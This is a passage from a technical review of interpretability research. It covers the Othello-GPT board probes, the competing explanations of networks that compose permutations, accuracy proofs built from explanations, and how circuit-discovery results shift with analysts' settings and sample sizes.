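Some algebra shows how the labels can make such a difference. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when $m$ and $t$ are equal. Suppose the activations contain both numbers, and a linear probe answers "black" when $w_1m + w_2t + c > 0$. A disc can be black in two ways, so the probe needs

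$$w_1 + w_2 + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 - w_2 + c > 0$$

Adding these gives $c > 0$. But a disc can also be white in two ways, which requires

$$w_1 - w_2 + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 + w_2 + c < 0$$

and adding these gives $c < 0$. No linear probe can meet all four conditions, even though both numbers are there to read. A nonlinear probe can combine them, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

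The 2022 measurements were therefore correct, and the two kinds of probe appeared to conflict because of the labels. Li and colleagues were wrong only about the form of the representation.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the new directions. They added a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the activations at every layer. They then counted the network's errors, meaning the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it predicted, given the altered board. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier, more complicated method and 2.72 with no intervention. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

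But a successful edit does not show that the vector is exactly the one the network uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies models trained on more than one variant of the game. Vectors from a probe for one variant could edit the board in another almost as well as that variant's own vectors, even when the two sets were only moderately similar.

In October 2026, Garg applied his headroom measure, which compares a probe's score with the score achievable from simple descriptions of the input. A baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips is 80 per cent accurate on colour. The linear colour probe scored 74 per cent, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the relative labels, a linear probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92 per cent of the headroom above a baseline of 0.81. These are the strongest figures for a linear code because the ceiling is known to be exactly 1,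 since the moves determine the board.

Garg's nonlinear colour probe recovered 45 per cent of the headroom, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89 per cent. The original nonlinear probe was more than 98 per cent accurate, so his lower figure probably reflects a weaker probe.

### When the network uses the board

The new labels settled how the network stores the board, but not how much its play depends on that board. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions, including one with a single layer and a single attention head. That model made legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe read its board about as accurately as it read the board from the first layer of the full model (91 per cent). But editing the board in one-layer models did not change their moves as it should have. Against Garg's baseline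 of 81 per cent, 91 per cent is only about half of the possible improvement, so these models' boards were also much less complete than the raw accuracy suggests.

Hazineh and colleagues concluded that shallow networks do not use the board to choose moves, which may be too strong. The edit seems to come after the model's only layer. If so, the only remaining step is to convert activations into scores, and no later layer can work out which moves the altered board allows. The network might still have used information about the board earlier, between its attention and its MLP.

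The same explanation fits their result for the eight-layer model. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probe was 99.5 per cent accurate. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the board by then, much as the counting network in Huang and Chang's study had already moved its count elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The order should be the reverse if the network works out the board first and then the legal moves. Moves appeared first more often towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal, so the network may have a shortcut. Yet editing the board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network probably has at least two ways to find legal moves,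 so a successful edit shows that it can use the board but doesn't show that it relies on the board alone.

### Local rules or one algorithm

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examines how the network works out the board. It describes one apparent rule for a short row of squares. If someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct it.

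The network's predictions of legal moves also seem to depend on local patterns. A move can be made legal by any of 1,036 arrangements of discs in a line. For 75.2 per cent of these arrangements, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detected a group of patterns including that arrangement. Removing such neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 per cent and hardly affected other squares. The researchers' best guess is that the network has many independent rules and no compact algorithm, though they could not rule out that it has both.

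Finding many local rules does not contradict the claim that the network represents the board, since the rules could be how it computes the board. It is harder to say whether they are evidence against a compact algorithm. A commenter on the study pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a computer ran them all at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. An eight-layer network cannot replay 60 moves one after another, so it has to do much of the work in parallel whether or not it uses a compact algorithm. The local rules are therefore very weak evidence against one. It would help to know whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, or whether the network's rare mistakes occur where particular rules misfire.

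The results also depend on the training data. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work on a version of Othello-GPT trained on about 140,000 championship games. Unlike the version trained on random games, it could accept a move after one sequence of moves but reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The original probe results were already some sign of a difference, since the nonlinear probe's lowest error on this version was 9.4 per cent. Writers should therefore specify which version of Othello-GPT a claim is about.

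In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) wanted evidence that did not rely on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and do not show how the whole board is arranged. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map that would turn one model's final-layer activations into another's. They found the models very similar, reporting up to 99 per cent accuracy even without paired examples to guide the match. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided.

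That seems doubtful, because all seven models use their final layer to predict the same legal moves, so these activations should be similar whether or not the models computed a board first. The study does show that models with different architectures can learn Othello, but the case for an internal board still rests mainly on the relative probe and the edits.

### Two accounts of the same permutation network

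The second dispute concerns networks that learn the operation of a group. A group is a set with an operation, which is a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. One element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, each element must have an inverse that undoes it, and how we bracket a longer combination must not affect the result. The hours on a 12-hour clock form a group under addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2.

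The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, called $S_5$, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two of these shuffles, $x$ and $y$, and name the combined shuffle $xy$, meaning $y$ first and then $x$. The score for each possible answer $z$ is

$$f(z\mid x,y) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

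Each hidden neuron $i$ adds a number that depends on $x$ to one that depends on $y$, and ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. The result raises or lowers the score of each answer, and $c(z)$ is a fixed adjustment.

**Matrices.** According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every possible answer. Mathematicians call such a translation of a group into matrices a representation. On the clock, each hour can be a rotation by 30 degrees, so that adding hours means multiplying rotation matrices. The score for answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ is then

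$$2\cos\big(30^\circ \times (a+b-c)\big)$$

For 9 + 5, the answer 2 scores 2, the answer 3 scores 1.73 and the answer 8 scores −2.

The network they studied most closely used two representations of $S_5$. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The two representations together accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and almost all of the input weights. Every active neuron belonged to one or the other. Removing the part of the hidden layer that corresponded to the standard matrix of the product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the parts they treated as noise did not raise the loss.

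In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up for shuffles of five and six cards and reached what they called "completely different conclusions". They noticed that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. The 24 shuffles of five cards that leave the first card in place, for example, form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another. The other 96 fall into four sets of 24, according to where the first card goes. These four sets and the subgroup itself are the subgroup's cosets. A neuron's input could be the same for every shuffle in a coset.

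Suppose a neuron helps to determine whether the combined shuffle moves the first card to position 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second shuffle moves the card from some position to position 5. The combined shuffle does what we want only if these two positions are the same. One input to the neuron can therefore be 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the position from which the second shuffle takes its card. The other can be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where the first shuffle puts the first card:

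- If both positions are 2, the inputs are 2 and −2. They cancel, and the neuron stays off.
- If the second shuffle takes its card from position 1 instead, the inputs are 4 and −2. The neuron fires and raises the scores of answers that put the first card somewhere other than position 5.
- If it takes its card from position 4, the inputs are −2 and −2. ReLU turns the negative sum into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed.

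Twenty-five card-position pairs are enough to identify any shuffle. Stander and colleagues supported this account with a series of interventions on the network.

### Why both accounts had evidence

The example neuron fits both accounts. Its five input values, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, add up to zero. Any set of values that depends only on where one card goes and adds up to zero over the five positions is a weighted sum of entries in the standard matrices. The neuron therefore passes both the test for cosets and the test for representations.

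Neither property implies the other. If we add 1 to every value of one input and subtract 1 from every value of the other, the inputs still cancel in the right cases and stay constant on cosets. But each input's values no longer add up to zero, so the inputs are not built from the standard matrices alone. Conversely, an input equal to the sum of the standard matrix's diagonal entries would pass the representation test and fail the coset test.

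Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that inputs with both properties have the form $a^\top\rho(x)\,b$, where $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for shuffle $x$, $a$ is a fixed vector, and $b$ comes from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of $S_5$, this set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrices rearrange them much as rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron rearrange its corners.

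They also explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network has a neuron for every pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ in the set, and the neurons' combined contribution to the score of answer $z$ is

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b-b')\big]$$

If $z$ is correct, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the shuffle that changes nothing, so its matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The product $b^\top b'$ is then largest when $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector. But the ReLU term is zero in that case, which removes what would be the largest penalties on the correct answer. With a wrong answer, the matrix rearranges the vectors, so some of the largest penalties apply.

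This account explains why networks in the first study learned the standard representation of $S_5$ much more often than the other representation with 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

Each of the earlier accounts left out an important step. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and the matrix of the product accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons. Stander and colleagues did not explain why the network would learn input values that work well for all the wrong answers. A careful observer in 2023 could have been confident about which representations the neurons used, but less confident about the matrix multiplication. After the coset study, researchers should have asked whether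 one neuron could satisfy both descriptions before deciding that one of them was false.

Mathematical work on training also supports part of the first account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how such representations emerge as a network learns to combine elements of a finite group.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove that a network is accurate. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a percentage that the true accuracy cannot fall below:

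1. The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it finds how far the correct answer leads every other answer in the ideal network.
3. It calculates how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead must survive.

If the ideal network's lead is 3 and the differences could remove at most 2, the real network must answer correctly. If they could remove 4, the program proves nothing about that pair. The bound is therefore valid even if the explanation is false, though it may be useless.

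Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. The proof is informative only if it is faster than this, because it must then use some real structure in the network. The ideal network treats all pairs of inputs alike, so one run is enough to find its lead.

The researchers trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and compared three ways of bounding their accuracy.

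| Basis for the bound | Average bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The new account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not reported here |

The bound averaged 50.4 per cent across the networks, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of them and zero for roughly half. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found 45 networks that did not fit their account. In some, the vector $a$ was not the same for every neuron in a circuit, and in others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The bound averaged 91.7 per cent across the other 55 networks.

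All 100 networks, including the 45 that the new account could not explain, had the properties described in the two earlier studies, so finding those properties in a network is poor evidence that anyone understands how it computes its answer. Before checking, someone who trains another network the same way should give the new account only about an even chance of fitting it.

Interventions did not reveal this problem. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the effects were in the same direction as before. A successful intervention therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and added little support for the coset account, although a failed one could have counted against it.

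Proofs have the opposite weakness. A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero may mean only that the program made overly pessimistic assumptions. The coset account's zero is ambiguous in this way, because its critics had to decide how to turn an informal description into a program. Even a high bound does not rule out other good explanations, since a different description of the same weights might lead to an equally good proof. Nobody has shown that the method can work for a large language model, where the difference between the ideal and the real network would be much harder to bound.

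### A call for continuous auditing

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with this dispute. The first two papers had both passed peer review, and it took a third to show that each was partly right. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue that people who want to use interpretability in medicine or finance cannot wait for such a paper, and they propose three remedies.

The first is a public platform where researchers can review work continuously and post replications, failed experiments and partial results that would not make a full paper. The second is a set of guidelines drawn from those discussions, such as testing a method on random networks. The third is a system that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the system would lower its rating of every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims.

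To answer the objection that standards would restrict a young field, Lan and colleagues propose only minimal ones, which anyone could challenge with evidence. They admit that they have not yet attracted the users such a platform would need or worked out who would govern or enforce the standards.

General guidelines would probably not have settled the dispute over permutations. Both early studies ran causal experiments, so both would have passed a checklist that required them. A record of dependencies looks more useful, since it could have shown that the matrix account relied on a multiplication step that nobody had explained. The Othello dispute offers some support for the platform, because the idea of a linear code appeared in a blog post before the paper that developed it.

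### New labels and a stricter test

New labels were enough to resolve the conflict over Othello-GPT because the earlier probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. When Nanda and colleagues labelled pieces by ownership instead of colour, the same kind of linear probe that had failed worked almost perfectly. In the permutation networks, both sets of labels already described the neurons correctly. Translating between them showed that the accounts were compatible, but someone still had to explain how the neurons produced an answer and test that explanation against the weights.

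Researchers can check for either situation by trying to restate one account in the other's terms. In Othello, colour is the product of ownership and whose turn it is, which explains why one probe fails and the other succeeds. For permutations, the translation shows that one neuron can fit both accounts, so finding more such neurons cannot decide between them.

The same check could help with hypothesis H, about how a language model judges statements. Suppose some prompts instruct the model to answer truthfully and others instruct it to lie. The model might store which answer it should give, TRUE or FALSE, and separately whether it should lie. A statement's truth would then depend on the combination of the two, just as a disc's colour depends on ownership and turn. A linear probe for truth could therefore fail on the mix of prompts even though the model had the necessary information. Before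 concluding that the model has no linear representation of truth, a researcher should also train a probe to read which answer the prompt calls for.

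## Circuits that change with the analyst's choices

The disputes over Othello-GPT and the permutation networks were between research groups, but a single researcher can also get conflicting accounts of one network by running the same circuit-finding program twice with different settings. Each run returns a list of components and connections, and the list alone does not show how much of it depends on the settings.

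### Three ways to find a circuit

A circuit search treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream.

**Patching one edge at a time.** Conmy and colleagues' program, ACDC, starts with the full graph and tries to remove each edge in turn. It replaces the signal on the edge with the signal from a corrupted prompt, a version altered so that the original answer no longer follows. Let $D(C)$ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output and the output when only the edges in $C$ carry their normal signals. ACDC removes edge $e$ if

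$$D(C\setminus\{e\}) - D(C) < \tau$$

where the researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the result. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A, because B still works, and then keeps B. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A.

**Gradient approximations.** Edge attribution patching applies gradient attribution to every edge at once. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several inputs on the way from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write its score for each number in the signal as

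$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

Here $a^k$ is the number's value after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, and $g^k$ is the gradient there. The program adds up the scores for each edge, averages them over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

**Learned masks.** An optimiser cannot adjust a plain on/off switch gradually, so Cao and colleagues use a random switch whose tendency to be on can change smoothly:

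1. Give each part $i$ of the network an adjustable number $\theta_i$.
2. Draw a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1, and compute $S_i = \sigma\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}(\log\tfrac{U_i}{1-U_i} + \theta_i)\big)$. A smaller $\beta$ pushes the result closer to 0 or 1.
3. Stretch the result a little and clip it, so that it can be exactly 0 or 1: $Z_i = \min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,S_i - 0.1))$.
4. Multiply each part by its $Z_i$, run the network and measure the task loss $L$.
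5. Adjust every $\theta_i$ to reduce the total loss

$$\mathbb{E}_U[L] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma\Big(\theta_i - \beta\log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\Big)$$

6. Repeat from step 2. The penalty strength $\lambda$ stays at 0 for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half and then stays constant.

The second term of the loss is the probability that a part is at least partly on, averaged over all $d$ parts. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\theta_i = 0$, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give mask values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The probability that the part is at least partly on is then 0.83. Lowering $\theta_i$ to −5 reduces this probability to 0.03.

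Cao and colleagues measured $L$ against labels for grammatical tasks. Someone looking for a circuit should measure it against the full model's output, because a mask fitted to labels can find something the network could do but doesn't. Even in a copy of BERT with random layers above the trained embeddings, masks fitted to labels reached 87.5 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 93.4 per cent in the trained model.

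### What the analyst has to choose

All three methods need a set of prompts and a measure of success. The researcher also has to decide what replaces the signals outside the circuit and, if the replacements come from corrupted prompts, how to corrupt them. A threshold, a target size or a penalty determines how many edges stay in the circuit.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much these choices matter. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and a circuit is an obvious way to do this. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would produce the same documentation.

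The model was GPT-2 Small and the task was IOI, the one with Mary, John and the drink. All the settings came from published software, and all the searches used gradient approximations. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about whether early, middle or late layers dominate and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

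The claims differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common one, with 41.1 per cent of the total, was that the behaviour is distributed and mainly in early layers. The next, with 28.5 per cent, was that it is sparse and mainly in late layers. Agreeing on any one setting in advance would not have helped much:

| Choice that all analysts make alike | What it decides | Pairs of claims that still differ |
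|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit against the full model | 59.4% |
| Ablation value | What replaces signals outside the circuit | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | Which quantity's gradients rank the edges | 70.2% |
| Threshold | How well a circuit must score | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How the altered prompts differ from the originals | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | How the prompts are worded | 72.3% |
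| Random seed | Which prompts are in the sample | 73.1% |

Some metrics also exaggerate small differences. A common score is $|1 - Q_C/Q_M|$, where $Q_M$ is how far the full model's preference shifts between the corrupted and the normal prompt and $Q_C$ is the same shift for the circuit. If $Q_M$ is 0.50 and $Q_C$ is 0.70, the score is 0.4. If $Q_M$ is 0.01 and $Q_C$ is 0.21, the gap is the same but the score is 20. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on single prompts usually came from a $Q_M$ close to zero.

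### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The median overlap between pairs of Mahale's circuits was only 4 per cent, measured as shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit. Differences in size can produce low overlap even when circuits agree, and these circuits ranged from 10 edges, in a third of cases, to 10,000, in more than a quarter. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap with it of just 0.1 per cent.

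Mahale gives the number of circuits of each size, so we can calculate the median overlap under perfect agreement. If every smaller circuit lay inside every larger one, and all circuits of the same size were identical, the median would still be only 5 per cent. The 4 per cent figure is therefore very weak evidence of disagreement. The pairs of equal size, which make up about a fifth of the total, provide better evidence. Only about one in twenty of them overlapped by more than 80 per cent.

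Circuit size also affects the claims, because size is part of each claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the share of pairs with different claims fell from 73 to 27 per cent. For random sets of edges of the same sizes, the share was 42 per cent, so the real circuits do carry information about the model. Before this correction, the random circuits had appeared more stable than the real ones.

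The 27 per cent is an average over large and small circuits, which gave very different results. All the circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim, probably because they include so many of the network's roughly 32,000 edges. At each smaller size, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs disagreed. These results come from one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M.

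### Different circuits that behave alike

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether finding two different circuits means that a network has two mechanisms. It uses a task with one rule. The model sees a string of unrelated words, then the start of the same string again, and has to copy the word that came next. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a fifth, mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

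In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, and circuits for the same band had an overlap of 0.39. Nearly all of the difference between circuits therefore came from drawing new prompts, so the low overlap is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The researchers then tested whether the edges found for only one band were specialised. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band and measured accuracy on every band. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the gain on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, replacing the activation at the final position with the activation from another band's prompt made the model give that prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time.

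These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for copying much more convincing, although the control models were tiny and their two mechanisms were unusually distinct.

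### Why the two studies disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that many different circuits can share one underlying mechanism. Mahale used their measure of whether two circuits get the same examples right and reached the opposite conclusion for IOI. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale argued that interchangeable circuits would have scored higher.

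This argument has two weaknesses. First, the smallest circuits were right only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing if the test is a choice between the two names. Two circuits that can no longer do the task will make unrelated errors, but this does not show that they use different mechanisms. Second, the larger circuits were up to 95 per cent accurate and kappa was still close to zero, so their rare mistakes hardly coincided. But mistakes on borderline examples could vary in this way even between two versions of the same mechanism.

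Bayat Makou and colleagues' agreement rates don't show that the circuits make the same mistakes either. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. The average circuit in these models was 88 to 96 per cent accurate, so two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on 79 to 92 per cent. Their case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the edges that helped every band, the exchanged activations and the positive control, and Mahale did not repeat these tests.

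The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method fixed, and each circuit in the four larger models retained at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method and included circuits that performed poorly. The kind of search may also matter. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits as small as ACDC's in the same four models, those circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the models' accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC's.

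The June and August results are good evidence, respectively, that low overlap alone does not establish separate mechanisms and that an analyst's written claim depends on the settings. Neither result establishes whether GPT-2 Small has one mechanism for IOI. Researchers could investigate this by testing, among the August circuits that perform the task well, whether edges found under one setting also help circuits found under another.

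### When several explanations fit perfectly

Even perfect measurements might not single out one circuit. An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough that they could list the candidates.

One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true.

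The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched each neuron's activations. The same neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we count only values above 1.5. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

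Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not solve the problem. The researchers tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the neurons so that every intervention had the predicted effect.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This suggests that a large language model, which has to do many things with the same weights, may have fewer alternative interpretations than its size implies. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added noise, so few inputs could rule out a circuit. But no network in the main experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

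Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if it is not unique. One working circuit may be enough to disable a behaviour, but a claim that the network computes OR before AND needs evidence against the alternatives.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

A circuit can also change because the researcher has used too few prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance of an edge as an average over all the prompts that could represent a task:

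$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

$S$ is the effect of patching edge $e$ in prompt $x$ with its signal from the corrupted prompt $x'$. Researchers estimate the average effect, $\mu_e$, from a sample of prompts and then apply a cut-off to the estimate. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average, and gradient estimates often varied by more than their average.

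Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but when a cut-off determines the circuit, small remaining errors can change which edges are included. Suppose there is room for only one of two edges, whose true average effects are 1.00 and 0.95, and each edge's effect has a standard deviation across prompts about equal to its average. With 100 prompts, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. If the errors are independent, the less important edge is chosen about 36 per cent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, it would almost never be chosen. If the edges are interchangeable, however, there is no fact about which one is *the* mechanism, so more prompts cannot reveal it.

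Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish unstable estimates, which better data can improve, from non-identifiability, which remains even with unlimited data. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it.

To measure stability, researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks, compared with about 0.8 when the prompts were newly generated or reworded. The repeats probably explain part of the gap, since a dataset drawn this way leaves out more than a third of the original prompts. Changing the method could have a larger effect. In a Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the task of completing a sentence with a later year. The two circuits shared about three edges, an overlap of 0.09.

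The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Reporting this number would be useful, but it should not be a pass mark, because the copying circuits with overlaps near 0.4 would fail although they behave alike, and a method that makes the same mistake every time would pass. Analysts should also check faithfulness before stability. In the same Llama model, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so differences between them are weak evidence about the model.

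### A less noisy score

Wu and colleagues reduce the noise with a small change to EAP-IG. The old formula gives every step between the two prompts the same weight, although the signal may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change that actually occurs:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose the signal goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4, with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 0 in the second, so the output changes by 3. CEAP gives $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 1 = 3$, while EAP-IG gives $\tfrac{4}{2}(1 + 0) = 2$. Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP's scores rank the branches in the same order as patching, while EAP-IG's may not.

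They tested both methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts from the same task. CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness. But CEAP did not remove the effect of wording. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other.

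Wu and colleagues infer that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. The copying study is a reason for caution about this inference, since non-overlapping edges may perform the same function. But Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which behaviour differed. They patched a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs into another sentence, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. More tests like this would show how often a difference in edges has practical consequences.

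### Keeping the edges that recur

If no single setting is clearly right, a researcher could keep only what survives under many. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this for graphs whose nodes are learned features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. The method builds one graph for a prompt, prunes it with $B$ different pairs of thresholds, and gives each edge the score

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{B}$$

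Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Edges that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 are "contingent", and the rest count as noise. If the settings simply ran from strict to lenient, the consensus would be the strictest circuit, so Parekh pairs strict node thresholds with lenient edge thresholds, and vice versa.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. Patching the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for equally many nodes of similar estimated influence and 34.2 for every node in the union. This is good evidence that the consensus picks out important nodes.

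An edge's score depends on which settings the analyst includes, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the edge is real. Parekh compares the scores to such probabilities but says explicitly that they are not probabilities. An edge that survives under 3 of 9 settings scores 0.33 and counts as noise. Adding three lenient settings that keep the edge raises its score to 0.5 and makes it contingent, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the network.

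All the settings also prune the same graph, so a large but mistaken influence estimate can survive every time. To know how strong the evidence from a perfect score is, we would need to know how often real and spurious edges survive. Suppose 95 per cent of real edges and 60 per cent of spurious ones survive every setting. A perfect score then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. If 5 per cent of all edges were real, a perfect score would raise the probability that an edge is real from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. In one of Parekh's analyses, the rank correlation between an edge's score and its estimated ablation effect was only 0.29.

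Keeping only the edges that appear in every circuit can also discard something the network needs. If half the runs keep edge A and half keep an interchangeable edge B, this rule drops both. In the largest Pythia model in the copying study, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. A majority rule is therefore safer than requiring unanimity, provided the researcher tests the resulting circuit.

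### Why a mask can fail under another ablation

A mask that preserves the output has passed a test with one kind of replacement. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to an answer's score and another subtracts 3. An optimiser set to remove as many parts as possible can drop both without changing the output, but removing only the first lowers the score by 3. The mask correctly shows that the network can do without the pair, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither part matters.

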